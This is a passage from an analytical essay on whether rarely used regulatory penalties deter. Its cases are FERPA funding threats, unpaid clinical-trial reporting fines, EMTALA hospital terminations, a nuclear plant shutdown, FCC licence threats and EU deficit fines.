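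Over-compliance of this kind can do serious harm. In 2007, a student at Virginia Tech killed 32 people. The state review panel's report, *Mass Shootings at Virginia Tech* (2007), found that staff who had been worried about him did not share what they knew, partly because they thought privacy laws prevented it. The panel concluded that the laws left ample room to share information about a dangerous student. The staff seem to have misunderstood the laws, and it is not clear that any of them was thinking about federal funds.

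Other refusals seem to have had more to do with convenience. For *Secrecy 101* (2009), reporters at the Columbus Dispatch, an Ohio newspaper, asked universities with leading football teams for the same set of documents, including passenger lists for team flights and reports of broken sporting rules. Some universities released the documents in full, while others removed names or refused and cited FERPA. All of them faced the same law and penalty, so the differences must have come from something else, such as cautious lawyers or a wish to avoid embarrassment. The University of North Carolina refused to give its student newspaper the names of students it had found responsible for rape and sexual assault, although FERPA expressly permits colleges to release them. The state's supreme court ordered the university to release the names in 2020.

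No study measures compliance with FERPA nationally, so we do not know what share of schools answer parents' requests within 45 days, how many records leak, or how often colleges withhold documents they could release. The 285 open investigations are weak evidence of compliance levels, since the country has about 13,000 school districts and most parents have probably never heard of the privacy office.

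We therefore cannot say whether the threat to withdraw funds has worked. The record shows that some schools broke the law, so full compliance cannot explain why none was punished. It is consistent with most schools complying out of habit and professional duty, but also with violations being common and parents seldom noticing. In either case, the penalty could have a large effect or almost none. Outsiders can check compliance for clinical trials in a public registry, but student files are private. Researchers could still test part of the law by recruiting parents at randomly chosen schools to request their children's records and counting the replies.

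### The department starts to threaten

In March 2025 the department began to use FERPA much more aggressively over how schools tell parents about changes to a student's gender identity. Schultz (2025), in *McMahon Says Schools With ‘Gender Plans’ Could Be Violating Federal Privacy Law*, reported that the department was investigating the state education departments of California and Maine over this issue. Washington State came under investigation later. Secretary of Education Linda McMahon also reminded schools that their federal funding depended on obeying FERPA, and the department asked every state for written assurance that its schools were complying.

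The U.S. Department of Education can open an investigation without a parent's complaint, but it did act on outside pressure. The State of California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) attributes the investigation there to the California Justice Center, an advocacy group, and the department traced its investigations of four Kansas school districts to complaints from another group, the Defense of Freedom Institute. When an agency waits for complaints, parents choose its cases, but in 2025 advocacy groups largely took over that role.

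On 28 January 2026, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) told California by letter that it had found the state in violation of FERPA. It found that schools were writing plans for students who wished to change their name or gender at school, that some districts kept these plans in "unofficial" files that parents could not see, and that state policy encouraged the practice. The department demanded six corrective actions, gave California two weeks to respond, and threatened to end all federal education funding to the state, about $4.9 billion a year.

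California replied that FERPA gives parents a right to see records when they ask, and that the letter named no parent whose request a school had refused. The department had written in March 2025 that FERPA does not require schools to volunteer information to parents. LeRoy Rooker, who had overseen the law at the department for 21 years, agreed in Chalkbeat's *Schools must share child gender identity info with parents* (2025) that schools need not notify parents, but said parents have a right to see written records about a student's gender identity. The department's position also has some support, because the law forbids a "policy of denying" access, and a school could have such a policy even if it had not yet refused any parent. After half a century with few enforcement cases, no court had settled the question.

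California sued on 11 February 2026, the day of the deadline. The same day, a federal judge temporarily barred the government from withholding any of the money, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Education*, an online record of the case. The two sides then reached an interim agreement and repeatedly postponed the next steps. By mid-November the docket still showed no ruling on whether the state had broken the law.

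The threat had some effect on what California told its schools. The department had demanded that the state inform districts that gender support plans are education records which parents may see. *California Sues Ed. Dept. in Clash Over Gender Disclosures to Parents* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the state wrote to local administrators to remind them of this in the week it sued. It had sent similar letters within weeks of the investigation's start. California maintains that it was restating existing law, so the letters may have been a small concession. The state conceded the part of the demand that was hardest to dispute and went to court over the rest.

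Any later change in California's schools will be harder to attribute to FERPA, because a district that now opens its files may be responding to a separate Supreme Court ruling from 2026. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, the Court ruled that parents had adequately alleged that policies of this kind violated their constitutional rights.

### Four districts in Kansas

The Kansas cases come closer to a comparison, because the department reached findings against four districts in the same state in the same month, April 2026. The districts responded in very different ways. *Federal agencies threaten to punish two Kansas school districts over gender-inclusive policies* (Smith, 2026) describes most of their responses.

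| District | Its response | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Topeka | Agreed to stop writing gender support plans and to let parents see existing ones | Settled the case |
| Olathe | Denied any violation but signed an agreement in May | Rejected the agreement and announced enforcement in August |
| Shawnee Mission | Denied any violation and signed nothing | Announced enforcement in August |
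| Kansas City, Kansas | Did not accept the proposed agreement and said it obeyed federal law | Sued in September |

All four districts faced the same threat, but only Topeka settled on terms that the department accepted. Its agreement can't be attributed to FERPA alone, because the department had also accused the districts of violating Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education, and they could lose funds under that law too.

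The Kansas City, Kansas, school district could lose $70 million in federal funding, according to *DOJ sues KCK schools in first-of-its-kind case* (Higginbotham, 2026), but the government sued before trying to withdraw the money. *Justice Department Sues Kansas City, Kansas Public Schools* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) also calls the case "first-of-its-kind", although the government had sued Miami University under FERPA more than twenty years earlier. An agreement in June 2026 had given the Justice Department a larger role in enforcing education law. If the department sues regularly, FERPA's enforcement pyramid will gain the intermediate step it has largely lacked.

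The government has stronger facts in Maryland than it had in California. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Cracks Down on School Districts Secretly “Transitioning” Students* announced enforcement against Anne Arundel County's schools. By the department's account, an assistant principal there had refused parents' request for their daughter's records. The department also gave the schools of Ann Arbor, Michigan, until 10 August to justify their policy.

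By December 2026 no state, district or college was known to have lost federal money for violating FERPA, but the department had stopped treating the penalty as dormant. McMahon said in a statement that the law "went unenforced" for decades and that this era was over (Salina Post, *DOJ sues Kansas school district over transgender guidelines, parental consent*, 2026). In Kreps and Wilson's model, an authority builds a reputation by punishing those who defy it, so the outcomes in California and Kansas City should matter more to other schools than the announcement did.

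The first serious attempt to use the threat shows why a very large penalty may deter less than its size suggests. A lawsuit costs little compared with the $4.9 billion at stake, and a judge who might let a modest fine stand while the case proceeds has good reason to freeze a penalty that could close programmes across a state. Before 2026 a school might have thought the department could stop its funds fairly quickly, but every district can now see that a state with good lawyers kept its money for months by going to court.

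The campaign has also been narrow. A district following the news in 2026 would learn that withholding records about gender identity was risky, but not how risky it was to sign a careless software contract. The new enforcement will probably deter only the conduct the department has singled out, if it deters anything.

### When Washington did withdraw school funds

The federal government has carried out this kind of threat before, under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited racial discrimination in any programme that received federal money. In 1965 Congress created large new grants for districts with many poor children, which gave segregated Southern districts a great deal to lose. Officials demanded desegregation plans and cut off funds to some districts that refused.

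*Paying for Progress* (2010), by the economists Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, used archival records to measure what the districts did. The potential grant per pupil varied between districts, so they could separate the effect of the money from other pressures. If the threat worked, districts with more at risk should have changed more.

The threat of losing federal funds worked up to a point. In 1966, school districts with larger grants at risk were more likely to desegregate just enough to receive their funds. The grants did less than later court orders to bring Black and white pupils together. But districts with more at risk were also less likely to be under a court order through 1970, which suggests that the threat achieved some of the desegregation that courts would otherwise have had to order.

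This is good evidence that school authorities respond to the possible loss of federal money, and that they respond more when the sum is larger. It is much weaker evidence about a sanction that is never used, because Southern districts could see others losing their funds. Federal officials could also count how many Black children attended school with white ones, so a district knew roughly what it had to do and could not easily pretend to have done it.

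The 1960s districts complied about as far as officials checked. The privacy office has mostly investigated complaints, so a district that wanted to do just enough under FERPA could focus on satisfying the few parents who complain.

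## Clinical-trial reporting: a fine never imposed and compliance that can be counted

Compliance with the rules on reporting clinical trials is easier to count than compliance with FERPA, because American law requires sponsors to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for withholding results, but no sponsor is known to have paid such a fine. Outsiders can therefore measure how well sponsors comply while the penalty goes unused.

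Missing results mislead doctors because sponsors are more likely to leave out disappointing ones. *The TrialsTracker* (Powell-Smith, Goldacre and colleagues, 2016) cites a review that found trials with negative or non-significant results were twice as likely to remain unpublished.

### A fine for defiance, not for lateness

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires whoever is responsible for a trial, usually the company or university that sponsors it, to submit a summary of the results within a year of the primary completion date. That is the day of the last patient's final visit to measure the trial's main outcome. A regulation that took effect in January 2017 clarified which trials the law covers and extended the duty to trials of products the FDA has not approved.

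The law excludes many studies, including the small early trials known as phase 1. Fewer than 15 per cent of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to fall under it, according to an article by FDA leaders, *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025). A sponsor seeking approval for a new product can also postpone the deadline by up to two years.

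Enforcement starts with a letter called a pre-notice. In March 2026 the FDA sent one to Duchesnay, a Canadian drug company, about a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents. The company had entered results into the system in June 2022 but had never completed the submission. The FDA asked for the results and a written reply within 30 days. It warned that if the company didn't comply, it might issue a notice of noncompliance, a formal public finding that the sponsor has broken the law, and then seek a fine. It also mentioned injunctions and criminal prosecution.

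A sponsor that receives a notice of noncompliance has 30 days to correct the violation, and the daily fine begins only after that. Until then, the FDA can seek only a single fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in a case. Both maximums rise with inflation. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) gives the daily maximum as $14,724. At that rate, a sponsor that held out for a year after the 30 days could owe about $5.4 million.

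A sponsor that misses the deadline by five years but reports as soon as the FDA's notice arrives owes no daily fine. The large penalty therefore applies to sponsors that defy the FDA, and one that is only late loses little by waiting for the notice, much as Telle suspected of the Norwegian importers.

### Reporting on time and reporting at all

In the law's early years, only about one sponsor in five complied, according to Powell-Smith and colleagues. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites figures showing that 13 per cent of the trials from 2008 to 2012 had reported within a year and 38 per cent had reported by September 2013. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre measured compliance again after the 2017 regulation, in a 2020 *Lancet* study of 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019.

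Goldacre's group at the University of Oxford, now the Bennett Institute, also runs a public tracker of trials the law covers. By February 2024, 16,135 of the 20,855 trials due to report results had done so, according to *Update on Enforcing Reporting Requirements for Clinical Trials* (Worst Pills, Best Pills News, 2024). The FDA published its own figure in April 2026.

| Trials | Reported within a year | Reported at any time |
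|---|---|---|
| From 2008 to 2012 | 13% | 38% |
| Due by September 2019 | 41% | 64% |
| Due by February 2024 | – | 77% |
| FDA analysis, April 2026 | – | 70% |

The right-hand column is kinder to sponsors than the law is, because it counts results that arrive years late. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* followed 300 completed or terminated trials of drugs already on the market. By July 2018, 204 of them had results on the register, but 177 of those had first appeared a year or more after the trial's primary completion. Only 27 of the 300, or 9 per cent, had results up within a year. (The register's staff check submissions before posting them, which explains some of the delay.)

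The share of due trials that have reported can also rise as late results come in, even if sponsors' behaviour does not improve. Suppose 100 trials fall due each year, of which 40 report on time, 40 report two years late and 20 never report. At the end of the second year, 80 of the 200 trials due have reported, or 40 per cent. At the end of the sixth, 400 of 600 have, or 67 per cent. This effect may explain some of the rise from 64 to 77 per cent.

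Extra time to report cannot explain the rise in on-time reporting from 13 to 41 per cent. Researchers identified the covered trials differently before 2017, when the rules were less clear, but the increase is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Sponsors seem to have become much more punctual under a law whose fine nobody had paid, though most still missed the deadline.

The drop from 77 to 70 per cent in the last two rows does not show that reporting got worse. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the FDA did not disclose the period it examined. The two counts also use different information, since the FDA can consult confidential files to decide whether the law covers a trial, while the Oxford group has only public data.

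By the tracker's count, 4,720 trials had overdue results in February 2024. The FDA had fined none of their sponsors, so the 3/*n* rule puts the chance of a fine for an overdue trial below 0.1 per cent. Even a warning was unlikely, because the FDA had sent 149 pre-notices since 2013, or about three for every hundred overdue trials.

### What the warning letters did

The few sponsors that got a letter usually seem to have acted on it. Reshma Ramachandran of Yale and her colleagues obtained 58 pre-notices that the FDA sent between 2013 and April 2021, 57 of them about missing trial information. The median time from letter to submission was 22 days (Craven 2021, *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*).

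We can't tell from a median how many recipients never reported. By April 2026, the FDA had issued 232 pre-notices and only eight notices of noncompliance, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. This suggests that few recipients delayed reporting for long, but the other 224 may not all have complied. Ramachandran found it unclear why the FDA had followed up some pre-notices and not others, and the agency has closed some cases because the company no longer existed.

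The records contain no comparison group of similar overdue trials whose sponsors received no letter. Some recipients might have reported anyway, but probably not so quickly. Suppose that half of overdue trials would report within a year without prompting, which is generous when so many stay missing for much longer. About 4 per cent would then report in any 22-day period, or roughly two trials out of 57. Because the median was 22 days, half of the recipients who reported did so within that time. Even if only 40 of the 57 ever reported, that makes about 20 trials instead of two.

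So the letters very probably worked, at least on the sponsors the FDA chose, though it may have chosen ones that were easy to persuade. Ramachandran could see no "rhyme or reason" in the selection. The letters went out in two waves, one in 2013–14 and another from 2020. None went to federal agencies, which also run trials and, according to Keyes and colleagues, report less reliably than universities do.

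It is much harder to say whether the threat of a fine contributed. In a single letter, the FDA reminded Duchesnay of a duty, showed that it had noticed this particular trial and threatened penalties. The FDA could isolate the effect of the threat, as the Austrian television-licence experiment did, by leaving the paragraph on penalties out of a random half of its pre-notices.

Stephanie Agu and Heidi Gertner, lawyers at Hogan Lovells who advise sponsors, think that many sponsors do not know about the duty or forget the deadline. They told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that companies and researchers tend to concentrate on publishing in a journal and overlook the register. A reminder would be enough for these sponsors, and a larger fine would not change their behavior unless they heard about it.

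At least one recent pre-notice failed to bring a company into compliance. In October 2026, the FDA sent Duchesnay a notice of noncompliance, seven months after its pre-notice, and sent another notice of noncompliance to Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

Only sponsors that defy the FDA after receiving a notice would test the fine, and there have been very few of them. In July 2026, the page of notices and penalties in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* guidance listed eight notices and no fines. Even if all eight recipients had defied the FDA, the upper bound on the chance of a fine for defiance would still be 31 per cent. The FDA had resolved the first five cases by December 2023, so the record is even weaker evidence of what would happen to a sponsor that refused to the end. The fine may well be a credible threat to the few sponsors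 that receive a notice but hardly matter to the thousands that never receive a letter.

### A petition for fines

In February 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) petitioned the FDA to enforce the law more strictly. It asked the agency to send at least 250 pre-notices a year until compliance improved, fine sponsors that ignored a notice of noncompliance, and publish the pre-notices. Until then, UAEM had needed freedom of information requests to see them.

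The FDA (2024) agreed only to publish the letters, which it had already put online by the time it replied. It refused to commit to a number of pre-notices because its staff had to check confidential documents by hand to confirm that the law covered each trial, and because other programmes needed the same staff. On fines, it replied that the decision to enforce was its own. It said that to impose a fine it would have to gather evidence, find witnesses and prove the violation before an administrative judge, after which the sponsor could appeal to a departmental board and then to a federal court.

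These burdens are real, but they seem smaller here than in most cases an inspector handles. Once the FDA has established that the law covers a trial and the deadline has passed, it only has to show that the results are missing from a government website. Every other sponsor would also learn from a single contested case how long a fine takes and whether the courts uphold it.

The FDA argued that its approach was already working, because more than 430 inspections of sponsors and investigators since 2017 had found few violations of the reporting rules. Yet nearly a quarter of the results due on the register were missing. The most likely explanation is that inspectors visit sponsors with products under review, who have good reason to keep their paperwork in order, whereas many of the trials with missing results belong to universities and small firms.

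Drug companies cannot sell a new drug without FDA approval, which gives the agency much more leverage over them than any fine. But according to UAEM (2024), the FDA told members of Congress in April 2023 that missing trial results would not prevent it from approving a product, so any company that had feared this no longer needed to.

### The messages of March 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It had sent pre-notices to less than a ninth as many recipients in the previous 13 years. Two weeks later the FDA announced the campaign and reported that 29.6 per cent of the studies "highly likely" to be subject to the law had no results on the register. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results.

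The messages were mild. The agency was seeking "voluntary compliance" and described them as an extra step before it considered further action. Citeline, a company that advises on trial disclosure, called them a blanket reminder and noted that they had apparently also gone to sponsors with valid extensions or with results still under review. A sponsor that knows another sponsor received a message in error will take its own less seriously.

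The campaign added a step at the bottom of the FDA's enforcement pyramid and left the top unchanged. A late sponsor can now wait for a message, then a pre-notice and then a notice of noncompliance before it faces the daily fine. An earlier reminder should help a good deal if sponsors had mostly forgotten the deadline, but if they were waiting to be caught, they learn from it that they have more time.

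Nobody has published a count of how many recipients went on to report, and a count would be hard to interpret because the FDA wrote to everyone at once, which left no comparison group. If it had written to a random half in March and the rest in September, it could have measured the effect from the register within six months at almost no cost. Makary had left the agency by June, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), and the only formal steps reported since then are the two notices in October. No fine was known by the end of November.

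### Why reporting improved without a fine

The legal duty itself seems to make a large difference. British universities also register trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, but the American law covers hardly any of those trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in October 2020, about 90 per cent of the universities' trials completed more than 13 months earlier had no results there. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* reports that fewer than 10 per cent of trials at German university hospitals had summary results on a register.

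The comparison is rough, because the American figures include drug companies, which report more reliably than universities, and European researchers may post their results elsewhere. But these differences are unlikely to explain all of the gap between about 10 per cent and 70 per cent or more. We also can't tell from the comparison how much the fine contributes, since no country has the American law without the fine.

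Journals are an unlikely cause. The main group of medical journal editors refuses to publish a trial unless its researchers registered it before enrolling patients, according to *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, a survey of American universities. That gives researchers a strong reason to register, but they can publish without posting results on the register. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 69 per cent of California university trials completed between 2014 and 2017 had appeared as articles, but only 46 per cent had results on a register.

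The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, can withhold grants from institutions that fail to report. For a university, that could be far more serious than the FDA's fine, and it resembles the threat behind FERPA. An official audit in August 2022 found that NIH had not ensured that all the trials it funded complied. The agency has since promised more enforcement and, according to Keyes and colleagues, has sent over 300 letters about possible violations, but most of the measured improvement came before that.

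Universities have also hired staff to report trial results. Keyes and colleagues surveyed American academic organisations in 2023 and found that 68 per cent had a policy on reporting results, up from 35 per cent in a 2016–17 survey. Median staff time had risen from 0.08 to 0.5 of a full-time post. The true rise may be smaller, because only 162 of the 249 organisations approached replied, and these included every major cancer centre. Johns Hopkins University improved its compliance markedly after it hired three dedicated staff and adopted a formal policy, and the Medical University of South Carolina reported similar success.

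The unused fine may have helped these employees. Keyes and colleagues write that the effect of fines "is unknown", but that until the first one is imposed, administrators use each annual inflation adjustment to remind colleagues of the penalties. An administrator who wants a busy professor to spend two days entering data can mention the fine of $14,724 a day, and the professor is unlikely to check whether anyone has paid it. So an unused sanction can be useful inside an organisation even if its lawyers know that the risk is negligible. However, this is only the administrators' own account, and nobody has measured whether professors heed the reminders.

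### Public trackers as a substitute for fines

In 2016 Powell-Smith and colleagues launched a website that ranked sponsors by how many of their completed trials had no results on the register or in a journal. Sanofi had published no results for 285 of its 435 trials, while Shire had published results for all 96 of its trials. The website's automatic search made many mistakes, and it disagreed with an earlier hand search on about a third of the trials that both had covered, but such errors could hardly produce so wide a gap. Both companies faced the same American law and unused fine, though the law did not cover all of these trials, so the penalty cannot explain the difference between them.

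The Oxford group's later tracker, which began in 2018 and is still running, focuses on trials covered by the law. It lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that this total assumes the FDA notified every sponsor the day after it missed the deadline. The FDA has sent only about ten notices of noncompliance, so very few sponsors have ever been at risk of a daily fine. The total is therefore better read as a measure of delay than as money owed to the government.

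Publicizing a violation partly substitutes for a fine because it damages the sponsor's reputation, and it requires no hearing or appeal. The best sign that this works comes from the news site STAT, which published the reporting records of 40 named institutions. Keyes and colleagues recount that a follow-up in 2020 found large improvements at the same institutions. STAT's articles probably explain only part of those improvements, because reporting was also improving elsewhere and institutions that start with a bad record have the most room to improve.

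A more recent attempt had a smaller effect. UAEM used the tracker's data to write to 39 sponsors with many missing trials. *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (UAEM, 2026) reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17 per cent between December 2025 and March 2026, though at some sponsors it stagnated or fell. The FDA's mass mailing came too late to have caused the rise, but there was again no comparison group. Most of these sponsors had by then been on a public list of offenders for years, and those that cared about being listed had presumably already reported.

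A tracker may also weaken the threat it is meant to support. The Bennett Institute's front page, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, shows the total fines the government could have imposed next to the total it has claimed. A sponsor checking its own record there can see that nobody has paid a fine.

Campaigners could use the same method for other duties to publish, including those in some AI laws, but only where outsiders can tell who must publish what, and by when. This is difficult even for clinical trials, because the register's managers do not publish their list of the trials the law covers. The Oxford group has to infer which trials are covered, and it invites sponsors to write in if it has wrongly accused them.

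## Last-resort powers that are rarely used, and laws enforced after long neglect

A fine on a drug company that withholds trial results would hurt almost nobody else. Other last-resort powers are harder to use because they also hurt bystanders. Closing a hospital may leave a town without emergency care, and closing a power station makes customers pay more for electricity. American regulators have both powers and have used each a few times.

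### Twelve hospitals in ten years

Congress passed the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) in 1986 because some hospitals were turning away patients who could not pay. The law requires emergency departments to examine everyone who comes in and to stabilise anyone with an emergency. A hospital that breaks the law can lose its contract with Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and the main payer for almost half of hospital stays.

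*Enforcement of the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act, 2005 to 2014* (Terp and colleagues, 2017) covers every investigation under the law in those ten years, using records obtained through a freedom of information request. Officials carried out 4,772 investigations and issued 2,118 citations for violations. More than a quarter of hospitals received at least one citation. The USC Schaeffer Center's summary of the study, *More than a Quarter of Hospitals Have Been Cited Under Anti-Dumping Law*, reports that only 12 hospitals lost their Medicare contracts, which is about one for every 177 citations.

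A hospital deciding whether to defy the government should ignore that ratio, because only hospitals that fail to correct a violation risk losing their contracts. *Examining EMTALA in the era of the patient protection and Affordable Care Act* explains that a hospital with a confirmed violation has 90 days to submit a plan for correcting it. If officials accept the plan, the investigation ends, although a separate office may still impose a fine, which at the time was at most $50,000. The 12 terminated hospitals were the ones that could not resolve their citations, so on these figures every hospital that failed to correct its violations was terminated.

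The reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound also gives a lower limit. If officials terminated only 78 per cent of the hospitals that failed to correct a violation, the chance of 12 terminations in 12 cases would be about 5 per cent, so the true figure is probably higher. But officials also decide which plans are acceptable, and they may have accepted weak ones from hospitals they did not want to close.

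They had good reason to avoid closures. Three-quarters of the terminated hospitals shut at least temporarily or cut back their emergency services, so a law meant to protect access to emergency care reduced it in those places.

The first violation costs a hospital very little. Zuabi, Weiss and Langdorf (2016), in *Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) 2002-15*, found 192 patient-dumping settlements, which averaged $33,435. Only about 8 per cent of confirmed violations led to a settlement, so the average fine per confirmed violation was roughly $2,600. Treating one seriously ill uninsured patient could easily cost more. The threat of termination gives hospitals a strong reason to correct a violation once officials have found it, but much less reason to avoid one in the first place.

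It is unclear whether patient dumping has become rarer. The share of hospitals cited each year fell from 5.3 per cent in 2005 to 3.2 per cent in 2014, while emergency visits rose. Terp and colleagues considered three explanations: better compliance, weaker enforcement and better access to care. Over the same period, the share of citations for poor record-keeping fell and the share for failing to examine or stabilise patients rose. Terp said this raised the question of whether the law had achieved its original goal. Investigations start with complaints, so the figures exclude any patient who was turned away and told nobody.

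Terminations were rare because milder steps settled almost every case. When those steps failed, officials used termination, the most severe step.

### A nuclear plant closed after years of warnings

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a nuclear plant to shut down. In 1979 it closed several over doubts about their pipe supports. Devanney, a blogger critical of the commission, reports that its chairman told a Senate hearing the closures would cost consumers "an arm and a leg". Devanney puts the cost at about $350 million over three months.

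The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania happened the same year. The companies that owned American reactors responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect each plant and reports in confidence to the company's chief executive. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of INPO, draws on more than a hundred interviews and credits the institute with much of the improvement in nuclear safety after the accident. The title refers to the risk that a disaster at one plant could turn the public and the government against all the companies.

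The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power to fine a company or close a plant. Companies heeded its private criticism partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could do both. A chief executive who ignored a bad INPO report had to expect government inspectors to find the same faults, and the NRC could then close the plant, cutting off its revenue. No regulator with comparable power backed the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

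The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how badly this arrangement could fail while the NRC did not use its power. INPO inspectors found 431 shortfalls there, 141 of them in how staff did their work. INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that nothing would improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change, according to a chronology by TMIA, a local campaign group. The company seems to have been more interested in finishing a new plant at Limerick.

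On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, where operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and having paper-ball fights. The company changed slowly even after the shutdown. According to TMIA, when INPO returned in October, it found little sign that senior managers had taken responsibility for conditions at the plant. The company's chairman and president left in 1988, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

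The closure therefore did what years of private warnings had not, though it took months and a change of leadership. Its effect on other companies is harder to establish. After 1987, any executive with a bad report from INPO could think of a company that had ignored one, and this probably made the reports more persuasive. But new rules and better training were already improving nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, and no study has separated their effects from that of the closure.

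Even at Peach Bottom, the deterrent effect of the NRC's earlier action did not last. Security guards were later found to have been sleeping at the plant, again with their managers' knowledge, and in 2008 the NRC issued a finding of low significance and no fine. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* argues that two such different responses to the same behaviour cannot both have been right. Part of the difference is explained by the fact that a sleeping guard is less dangerous than a sleeping reactor operator. Still, a company comparing the two cases would have struggled to predict what the NRC would do next time.

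### Broadcast licences and a pending merger

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American television stations and can revoke their licences, but it has not revoked one for more than 40 years, according to TheWrap's *FCC Readying Early Review of Disney Broadcast Licenses Amid Kimmel Kerfuffle*. The last station to lose its licence over its programmes, in 1969, was one in Jackson, Mississippi, that had defended segregation on the air, according to the public broadcaster PBS. Paulson explains in *Five questions* that the FCC would have to proceed against one station at a time, with documented reasons, and that each case would take years. A broadcaster's lawyers could reasonably have treated the threat of revocation as remote.

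Broadcasters nevertheless reacted quickly to a threat in September 2025. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to what the comedian Jimmy Kimmel had said on ABC after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, and said "we can do this the easy way or the hard way" (quoted in WNYC's *Why ABC says the FCC is attempting censorship*). Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many of the local stations that carry ABC's programmes, dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC's owner, Disney, briefly suspended it. Carr has denied threatening anyone.

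In April 2026 Kimmel made another joke that angered President Trump, and this time Nexstar and Sinclair kept him on the air. Awful Announcing, a sports media website, points out that the previous September the station owners had needed the government's approval for a pending merger. The comedian, the station owners and the licences were the same in both cases, so this is close to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that the owners had been worried mainly about the merger. TVREV's *Why FCC License Threats Over TV News Are Mostly Political Theater* similarly argues that the FCC gets more influence from approving deals than from the remote possibility of revoking a licence. The merger may not explain the whole difference, though, because the owners had also seen in 2025 how angrily many viewers reacted to the suspension.

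A regulator can threaten a company more easily by withholding an approval than by revoking a licence. The FCC has to prove a case and defend it in court to revoke a licence, but it can hold up a merger just by waiting, and the delay costs the companies money from the first day.

Later in April the FCC put further pressure on ABC by ordering the network's eight stations to apply for licence renewal between two and five years early (CBS News, *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals*, 2026). Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) reports that the FCC had not used its power to demand early renewal for more than half a century, though the campaign group Free Press found one exception, an order against a small broadcaster two days earlier (*Brendan Carr Bricks His Jimmy Kimmel Bank Shot*). The official reason was possible discrimination in ABC's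 diversity programmes. Disney sued in August, arguing that the FCC had passed over less intrusive ways to investigate (Katz, *ABC Says FCC Used License Renewals to Retaliate Against Disney*, 2026).

On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan halted the FCC's early licence review of ABC. She found that ABC was likely to prove that the FCC was retaliating against it for its programmes. She wrote that an early review was enough "to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" because a station could lose its licence at the end of the process. Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that she refused to bar the FCC from making other threats because ABC had not specified them. The FCC called the ruling wrong and expects to win in the end.

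The judge was applying a legal test and did not measure how broadcasters behave. ABC itself went to court, which suggests it was not paralysed. But her reasoning fits what over-cautious colleges do under FERPA, since dropping a joke costs a network much less than defending eight licences.

The long record without revocations is almost no evidence of how well broadcasters have obeyed the law, because the FCC's powers are too drastic for ordinary offences and the constitutional protection of speech makes them hard to use against programmes. The threats since 2025 also largely targeted speech that broke no clear rule. If they changed what stations broadcast, the stations were over-complying, which is a harm caused by the power and not evidence that it works.

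### A deficit fine of zero

Governments have been just as reluctant to punish each other. European Union rules require member states to keep their annual budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. The Council, in which the member governments vote, can fine a country that uses the euro if it exceeds the limit and ignores instructions to reduce its deficit.

In July 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. Portugal's fine should have been 0.2 per cent of its GDP, or about €359 million. On 9 August the Council set both countries' fines at zero.

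The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) shows that the formal reasons for a fine had little to do with the outcome. The Council found no severe downturn or unusual event that would excuse Portugal. It also rejected Portugal's argument that a fine would make the deficit harder to correct, reasoning that 0.2 per cent of GDP was too small to matter much. It cancelled the fine anyway, citing Portugal's earlier spending cuts and its promises of more. The economic affairs commissioner, Pierre Moscovici, gave a more political reason. "Sanctions, even symbolic ones, would not have been understood by the public," he said, according to The Local, at a time when many Europeans had doubts about the EU.

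Portugal then corrected its deficit. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2017/1225* (2017) records that by November 2016 the European Commission had concluded that the country was taking effective action. The threat may have helped, since Portugal had offered to freeze some spending and make further savings when it asked for the fine to be cancelled. The EU could also still have suspended part of Portugal's regional funding, because it had only postponed that decision, according to EUbusiness. But Portugal's economy was growing again, which reduces a deficit even if the government does nothing.

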